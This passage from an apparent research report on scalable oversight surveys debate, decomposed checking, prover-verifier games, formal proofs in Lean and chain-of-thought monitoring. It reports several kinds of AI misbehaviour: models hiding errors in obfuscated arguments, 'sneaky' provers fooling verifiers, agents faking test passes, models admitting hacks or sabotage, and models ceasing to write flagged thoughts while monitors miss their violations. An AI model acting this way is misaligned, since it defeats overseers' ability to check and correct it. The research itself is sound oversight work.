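The study by Zhang and colleagues had no human participants. Their own figures for the 20-by-20 example, 3.3% and 91.1%, depend on assumed rates of human error. They also assume that someone who multiplies the matrices directly, with a calculating tool and the same total effort, gets it right 93.8% of the time. That person could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, which is above their 5% target, so the five small tests perform better. If the direct method were half as mentally demanding as they assume, it would meet the target too. It is therefore still an open question whether splitting a review into small checks helps real people.

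In simulations, one language model acted as a verifier and questioned another. The verifier could ask anything, so the chance that its questions would expose an error was unknown. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers without making it change them, and 15% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a ratio of 2.0 on the same questions.

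*Trust but Verify* (2026), which studies the same kind of exchange, offers an explanation: a model verifier may reject sound arguments or miss flaws when working near the limit of its competence. The strong results on GPQA came from chemistry and physics questions that the verifier understood well enough to keep objecting. A non-expert who cross-examines a model about quantum chemistry is beyond the limit of their competence from the start.

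A chain of thought also lacks the features that made the schedule checkable. The organiser wrote the list of requirements, so any conflict had to violate one of them. In a chain of thought, the model decides which steps to write down and may leave out the one that matters. For example, random checks of the true statements in the argument for neon would never have exposed the missing comparison with helium.

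Even when the flaw is a false step, checking steps at random is inefficient. If one step in 200 is false, a reviewer needs 598 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding it, so reading all 200 would be quicker. Each check also requires someone who can tell whether the step is right.

*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, considers tasks written as a computation that occasionally relies on a person's judgment. It describes questions that let a program catch a false claim using only a few of those judgments. Zhang and colleagues point out that this approach treats the human judgments as correct by definition. It reduces how often an overseer has to judge something, but does not help them judge correctly.

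### Judges who see one step each

Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument without any of them seeing all of it, a method they called factored evaluation. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold.

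The study covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. The procedure accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely enough to be true. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance, so whatever they learned came from the argument.

At its best setting, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. But the researchers chose that setting after seeing the results, and it required a probability of only 23% from the most sceptical judge of each step. With a more ordinary setting, the procedure accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones, a ratio of roughly 1.5. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those supporting false claims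 the experts had made up.

The judges' most common mistake was to overlook missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the film made political statements, criticised Chinese communism and had a politically charged reception, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They included no evidence that the political statement was the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that something is missing.

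Dividing an argument can also remove the context that exposes an error. In a film review, Ebert called some characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were high-school students. The rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. These judges lacked only the text of the review, but in a specialist subject they would also lack the knowledge needed to judge a single step.

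### Errors that nobody can find

The overseer can have a second model look for the faulty step. This is the idea behind debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. In recursive debate, one adviser breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks one to attack, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle. Ideally, the judge has to examine only one small question, however long the full argument is.

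In 2020, when Barnes and Christiano tried such debates with people on physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often defeat this method with an obfuscated argument. It contains an error somewhere, but neither debater can tell where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and divides all the possible factors into ranges:

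1. There is no factor in the first range.
2. There is no factor in the second range.
3. The same holds for each remaining range.

Both debaters know from the quick test that at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater would have to find a factor to identify a false one. If they guess, they will probably pick a true claim and lose.

A judge cannot reject every argument of this form, because a correct argument may also be long and depend on every step. If one 1,000-step argument is sound and another has a single hidden error, a judge who checks 50 steps of each will find no error in either 95% of the time. An honest critic of the flawed argument may say "I know there is a mistake, but I can't find it," but a dishonest critic can say the same about the sound one, so the judge cannot tell them apart by what they say.

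The debaters could instead write out everything in steps a person can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may not be practical. An argument that is short when an AI system can rely on its own concepts may become too long for the system to write out in that form.

### Pricing the doubt

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a version of debate in which the critic does not have to find the error. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into parts, and an estimator, Bob, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a person judges the final question. Alice earns points only to the extent that Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she named.

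Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each part has a 90% chance of being true, but that they cannot all be true. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. Whichever part she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten smaller parts in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Hiding the error therefore gains her almost nothing, and Bob wins without finding it.

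Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough for this, using not much more computation than Alice. For an honest Alice to win, however, two further assumptions must hold. She must know the right answer to every part that might come up, and her argument must be stable. Stability limits how much small doubts about the parts can affect the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part is wrong.

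A small ρ (the Greek letter rho) means a robust argument. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion rests on that majority. If ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong, the majority disappears and the conclusion is certain to fail. Each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A proof of 100 steps that needs every one of them is much more fragile. If one step, chosen at random, is wrong, the proof is certain to fail, even though each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 1 / 0.01 = 100.

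The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 256 for the drug studies example and 1 in 100 million for the proof example. The method therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence than for the long derivations that reasoning models often produce. It also rejects correct arguments that have no stable version. This is safer than accepting wrong ones, but it means that a rejection does not show the answer is wrong.

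The method also assumes that the person's final judgment is right. A debate about an enzyme must therefore end in a question that someone who doesn't know biochemistry can answer correctly. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters. An earlier version used a mistaken definition of stability that invalidated the main result, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

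Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. Their training repeats two steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

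In the next round, the verifier also trains on the latest sneaky solutions, so it gradually becomes harder to fool. Training a model on human approval includes no comparable step for the raters.

People with limited time then judged the solutions. Training a prover only to get answers right made its solutions hard for people to evaluate. With the new method, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Solutions that were harder for the small verifier to catch were also harder for people to catch. An overseer who faces a deceptive model should therefore rely on the trained verifier rather than on their own reading.

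The method also reduced accuracy. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid it by training one model, the solver, only to get the answer right and using another, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They add that the original method may have done badly partly because the prover could not reason before writing its proof.

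Kim and Lee report that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation is a post-hoc explanation, so it could help an overseer judge the answer but would be poor evidence of how the solver reached it.

Both studies used school problems with known answers. Most adults can solve such problems given enough time, so the people in Kirchner's experiment lacked time rather than knowledge. Neither study shows that a layperson could check a translated derivation in quantum chemistry.

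### Letting a program check every step

Mathematics has a much stronger method, the proof assistant, which is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The author has to write the proof in a formal language and include every step, however obvious. The program then accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how persuasive its style is.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to be checked this way, using the proof assistant Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The theorem's history shows how hard such proofs are to check by reading. In the first year after a prize was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 wrong proofs. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, experts took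 two months to find a serious gap, and he took about a year to fix it.

Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean version in 11 days. It follows a simplified form of Wiles's argument, runs to 13 million lines and contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. No one has to read the 13 million lines to know that the theorem follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of the system.

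Writing formal proofs used to take so much work that few people outside specialist projects could use this method. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that people no longer need to write Lean proofs themselves, because AI can generate them. An overseer can therefore ask for a formal proof instead of an explanation, at least for a mathematical claim.

### What the program leaves to people

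Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the overseer thinks it means. If the word "positive" were missing from Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. This would happen if the statement covered only values of *n* both greater and less than 2, since no numbers qualify.

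Anthropic guarded against this by using a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Agents also checked whether intermediate statements were true before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones.

The statement of Fermat's theorem is unusually easy for a layperson to understand because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Many theorems depend on definitions that take years to learn. Software has the same difficulty. Suppose a model proves that its program for sorting names always returns a list in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification. The specification must also require the output to contain every name from the input, and only someone who understands the program's purpose will notice that this requirement is missing.

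The overseer also needs to know which assumptions the proof used. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean that let the firm produce a bogus proof of the theorem that appeared to pass. Lean had two ways of evaluating a piece of text, and in one unusual case they gave different results. The bogus proof used both results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks the logic, and the Lean team fixed it within five days.

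A layperson could have caught this bogus proof. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and Trail of Bits shows that the list for its proof had a fourth entry besides the three standard ones, which meant the proof also relied on Lean's compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs confirmed it. An overseer can check the names on such a list without knowing number theory, but someone has to tell them which names belong there.

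### Where no such checker exists

Programs can check formal proofs, arithmetic, schedules, and software with a precise specification. They cannot check most of the answers people seek from doctors, lawyers, historians, or policy advisers, because no fixed rules determine which conclusions follow from the evidence. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work, and contested judgments from their guarantees for the same reason. They also exclude questions for which the evidence is unavailable.

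Many specialist answers combine claims that can be checked without knowing the subject with claims that can't. A program can check the algebra in a quantum chemistry derivation, but not whether the starting equations describe the molecule well enough. It can confirm that a dose matches a patient's weight, but not that the drug is right for the patient. A reviewer can check that a cited source contains the quoted sentence without learning whether the sentence is true.

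## Does it help to have a second model argue the other side?

The argument that neon has the highest ionisation energy contains no false statements, but a second model that knows chemistry could point out that it never compares neon with helium. A layperson who could not have found this flaw alone can then look up the two values, about 21.6 electronvolts for neon and 24.6 for helium, and reject the answer.

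Debate rests on the hope that a second model arguing the other side will help the overseer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. This condition may not hold, because an opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error, as in the obfuscated arguments about prime numbers.

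An opponent can also attack a right answer. If the first model had correctly said helium, the second might object that neon has ten protons to helium's two, so it must hold its electrons more tightly. The proton counts are right, and a reader who does not know that neon's outer electrons are farther from the nucleus and partly shielded from it cannot answer the objection. A table of values would settle this dispute, but many specialist questions cannot be settled by looking up a value.

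### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Someone reading a chain of thought is too, except that they cannot ask it questions.

A more important difference is that in most experiments the researchers choose the consultant's side, and they choose the wrong one half the time. A model in ordinary use argues for the answer it has reached, which may be right 90% of the time. Michael and colleagues used the even split to make consultancy comparable with debate, and to imitate the worst behavior that training on human approval might produce.

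When a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores 50%, whereas a judge who always believes a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. The finding that debate beats consultancy therefore applies mainly to advisers who may be dishonest. A few studies use open consultancy, where the model picks its own side, which is much closer to reading a chain of thought.

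### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, take turns as advisers and judges. The judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers had read. Advisers could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two advisers and 74% after a consultancy with one, although the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, there was no difference between the two methods.

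The judges' mistakes suggest why skill might matter. In just over half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled adviser would obscure it more effectively. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had missed an argument or a piece of evidence it could have used. A more skilled debater would miss fewer of these.

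Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with stronger models as advisers and the same kind of story. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. In tests with models as judges, the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, for example by selecting the most convincing of several drafts. This lowered the judges' accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate.

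The gains were less clear when the judge could already see all the evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers assigned the consultant's side. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the advisers had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

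The judges in these experiments did not have the story's text, but they could understand any sentence quoted from it, so a genuine quotation gave them evidence they could use. Quoting a chemistry textbook is much less helpful to a judge who has never studied chemistry.

### Unfamiliar science, with nothing to quote

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) came closer to an overseer's real situation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements on ten topics that few people know well, including nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of each pair in three turns of up to 100 words each, and neither copy had a hidden text to quote from.

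The study collected 507 human judgments in five conditions. People chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The table gives the results for the two main conditions. The numbers of people were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
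| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Right at the end | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Average confidence, before → after | 57% → 73% | 58% → 68% |

The consultancy results are worrying because people became much more confident but no more accurate. Debate did better because people gave up fewer right answers, 4 of 38 compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. They corrected 19 of 54 initial mistakes (35%) after a debate, a slightly smaller share than the 16 of 39 (41%) after a consultancy. An opponent seems to have protected people from a misleading adviser more than it helped them correct their own errors.

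The size of the gain also depends on who took part. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let them measure changes in both directions. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than ordinary readers might have.

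A final score of 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this group alone might have done no better than guessing. People in two other conditions also read a debate before discussing it with others. Including them gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That is better than chance, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.4, the same as for readers of raw chains in the exam experiment.

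The debates should not have been especially hard to judge. One was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had researched them and given up. The side arguing that there was a ban pointed to Concorde. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. Any reader who has heard of Concorde has a good reason to prefer the first side. Carro and colleagues had told the advisers to stay consistent with either the true or the false general belief, so the false side often had to deny that a well-documented technology existed.

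People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the sample. Combining three readers' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people talk to one another did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose by about five points.

Debate did not consistently help models acting as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already.

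### When people already have an opinion

An overseer may have strong views about a subject without knowing much about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, with advice from copies of GPT-4o that had sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

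The consultancy average hides large movements in both directions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, about half of the judges who had the right answer gave it up. Overall, judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Debate's 70.1% accuracy corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3.

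Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream beliefs, who finished 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Sceptics improved with either method, and the gap of about 5 points between the two could easily be due to chance. All 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so the results for either group might differ in a larger sample.

### Critics and the flaws they invent

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. No model had to defend an assigned answer, and the baseline was open consultancy, so the test was fairer than most.

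The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every answer. In those three pairings, the score rose by 7 to 16 points and judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the score hardly changed. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, so further rounds of rebuttal made no difference.

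Debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Where debate failed, judges stopped working through the problem themselves once they had a critic to read. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the rest of its correct verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarised what the other models had written.

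Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the study had no human judges. But the two conditions describe the overseer's difficulty well. The first is easy to meet, because almost any capable model judges quantum chemistry better than a layperson does. The second is hard, because the layperson often cannot check the objection. They can improve their chances by asking for objections they can test, such as an input that makes the program fail or the page where a source says the opposite.

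Critics also make mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics sometimes invented problems. In their own experiment, critics more often approved a wrong answer than invented a fault in a correct one.

Even a fairly good critic produces many false alarms when it reviews a strong model. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. In 1,000 answers, it objects to 80 wrong ones and 180 right ones, so 69% of the answers it objects to are right. Its silence is more useful, since 97% of the answers it doesn't object to are right.

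A critic can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find errors that experts had identified in solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the best model named the first real error in 69% of the flawed solutions. It did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program through faulty reasoning, finding the fault only 40% of the time. Human programmers scored 26% on that task, which suggests that the faults were partly a matter of opinion.

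These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. If the critic correctly rejects a solution but blames a sound step, the overseer may ask the first model to repair that step and then accept a second wrong answer.

### Checking that confirms a wrong answer

People might be able to avoid relying on a critic by doing their own research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to try this on 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes per question searching online.

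GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on 74%. The half who had also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate scored 73%. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They suspect that confirming any part of the explanation made participants more confident in its conclusion.

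In one Lojban question, participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's list sensibly suggested looking up both words, but it also suggested checking that the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so confirming their meaning gave no evidence for either option (a likelihood ratio of 1). A participant who confirmed it might still trust GPT-4 more because it seemed to know Lojban.

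The study does not prove that bias was the cause. GPT-4 may have been wrong precisely where online sources are misleading, in which case an unbiased researcher would also have become more confident. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

The same bias could affect a debate judge who knows or can guess which answer the model would give if asked directly. An overseer can reduce the risk by reading both sides before finding out that answer.

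### Does the judge beat simple deference?

Recchia and colleagues argue that any method of oversight should do better than simply accepting the model's answer. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the judge is right 75% of the time after hearing a debate, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
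|---|---|---|
| Model right | 675 | 225 |
| Model wrong | 75 | 25 |

If the judge's answer is final, 750 answers are right instead of the model's 900. The judge disagrees with the model on 300 questions, correcting 75 mistakes but overruling 225 correct answers. An overseer could still use the disagreements to choose which questions to send to an expert, since those 300 questions contain 75 of the model's 100 mistakes.

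Overruling the model only when very confident may not be enough either. The most confident readers in Carro's experiment were right 75% of the time, so they too would have done worse than a model with 90% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on about 85% of the same statements before it read any debate, so readers who copied its answers would have done far better than those who weighed the arguments.

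In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions from the same four fields before and after chatting with a model that had been right on exactly three of them. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, compared with the model's 75%. They corrected 72 of its 192 wrong answers but rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Showing people arguments for both answers beforehand made them better at resisting the model's mistakes but did not reliably improve their overall accuracy.

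Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022: people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On the factual exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Deferring in this way can improve on the model's answers only while people know things the model does not.

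That advantage may already be small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception, among other things. People were right when the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Always choosing the better answer would have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to about 78%. Choosing by each side's confidence raised it to only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

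On the questions where the model was least sure, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results do not rule out that debate could be useful. The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* used OpenAI models from 2023 and simple forms of help, and neither tested a debate in which the advisers answered each other. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), adds that the findings "say little" about the wider promise of such methods.

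Deferring to a model, however, does not protect a judge when the model argues for a wrong answer on purpose. The judges in Michael's experiment faced advisers who did this. They would have been right 50% of the time if they had trusted a single adviser, and were right 84% of the time after hearing both sides. Judges that accurate would improve on any model that is right less than 84% of the time, but the judges in Carro's experiment would improve only on a model that is right less than about 58% of the time.

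## Can the text reveal misconduct when its subject is beyond the reader?

A judge who cannot tell which of two advisers is right could easily choose between them if one admitted to cheating. Models sometimes make such admissions in their chains of thought.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair its payroll program, and a manager who has never programmed reads the agent's chain of thought. In one run, the agent writes that it cannot get the overtime calculation to work, so it will make the test report a pass anyway. The manager can understand this because the agent states its plan in ordinary words. In another run, the agent reasons carefully about rounding, then rounds each day's pay instead of the week's total, and some employees lose a few cents. The manager will probably miss this mistake, because the agent didn't notice it either and so never mentions it.

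*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives examples of admissions that researchers have found in real chains of thought, including "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of the other kind. DeepSeek-14B was checking a program for security flaws. The program was written in C, where a null character marks the end of a piece of text. According to the model's analysis, a null character in the middle of some text would make the program measure the text as too short, reserve too little space for a copy and then overflow that space. The analysis was wrong because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the measuring function, so they never copy more than the program measured. A jury of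 three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the analysis, although they had the code and a reference answer. Two human reviewers rejected it.

### Why models give themselves away

Developers usually reward only the final answer or action, so a model can admit a hack in its chain of thought without losing reward, even if admitting it in the reply would reduce its reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that monitors caught more misbehaviour by reading chains than by watching actions alone, even when the monitor was less capable than the model it was reading. This is encouraging for a non-expert, because it suggests that recognising an admission takes less ability than doing the task.

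The same team found that developers can easily destroy this advantage. When training also penalised a model for thoughts the monitor flagged, the model learned to stop writing those thoughts without necessarily learning to behave.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain might reveal misconduct. The model may need to write to carry out a difficult plan, or it may just tend to think aloud. They concede that nobody knows how much each reason contributed to the admissions found so far. The difference matters because a tendency can disappear, and some harmful acts, such as deleting a test, need little planning. They therefore warn that where a model has no need to write, a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence of safety. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to establish which dangerous things a model can do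 without its chain.

Korbak and colleagues also say that ordinary development could make chains of thought less revealing. More reinforcement learning could make the text less like readable English. Rewarding polite final answers could also affect the chain, since the same model writes both. If developers show chains to users, the users could report problems, but developers might then feel pressure to train the chains to look respectable, so the paper makes no recommendation on whether to show them.

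Protecting the chain could also have drawbacks. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that rewarding good reasoning steps might be worthwhile even if it makes chains harder to monitor.

### Misconduct that never reaches the text

A chain can fail to reveal misconduct even if nobody has penalised the model for writing about it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models on tasks where the prompt asked for one thing and the reward favoured another. They trained control models on the same prompts with a correct reward. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the chain, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim.

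By the end of training, the models with the faulty reward broke the instructions in 87% of their outputs, compared with 5% for the control models. The monitor flagged only 18% of the violations. On one task, models wrote up to three times the permitted number of words, though their chains of thought were mainly about how to stay within the limit.

The table gives a score for how well the monitor told the two groups of models apart:

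score = share of outputs from wrongly rewarded models that it flagged × share of outputs from control models that it left alone.

A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The figures are averages over the three models. The last column gives the results of a remedy that Yan and Hewitt propose.

| What the prompt asked for | What the faulty reward favoured | Score after ordinary training | Score with the remedy |
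|---|---|---|---|
| A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| A fair comparison of two equally good responses | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| A correct program | Passing some tests but failing at least one | 0.17 | 0.82 |

On the programming task, the monitor succeeded mainly when the chain included a draft of the program, which it could check for bugs. That takes programming skill, so the payroll manager could not have done the same. In some training runs, the chains shrank to phrases such as "Output code", from which even a programmer would learn nothing.

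A stronger monitor helped only a little. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average score by 0.12, but the new monitor was no better at catching the bias towards Gemini, because the chains rarely mentioned it. Longer chains did not reliably score higher. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, one model's chains averaged 250 words and scored 0.14, while another's averaged 236 words and scored 0.51. The second model listed more topics to cover, which was a sign that its response would be long.

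In their remedy, the developer trains the model twice. After the first round, another model compares outputs that earned high and low rewards and guesses what earns a high reward. In the second round, the developer adds this guess to half of the prompts, but trains the model to produce the resulting chains without seeing it. This teaches the model to write down what it is aiming for. The monitor then caught 85% of violations, up from 18%, and chains on the programming task now contained sentences the manager could understand, such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

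The remedy exposes the misconduct but does not prevent it, since the models still broke the instructions in 79% of their outputs. It also caused false alarms. Some control models wrote that they were aiming for a tie regardless of the responses' quality. This was the right aim for responses that people had rated equally good, but the monitor flagged it as suspicious.

The higher detection rate makes the absence of a flag stronger evidence that an output involves no such violation. If 10% of outputs involve one and the monitor never raises a false alarm, the chance that an unflagged output involves one falls from 8% to below 2%.

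### A faithful chain and a competent monitor

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring a chain can fail. The chain may lack the necessary information, readers may be unable to understand it, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear text. The hidden preference for Gemini is an example of the first, and the jury's verdict on the C program is an example of the last. Making a chain more faithful may help with missing information, but it does not make the monitor more competent.

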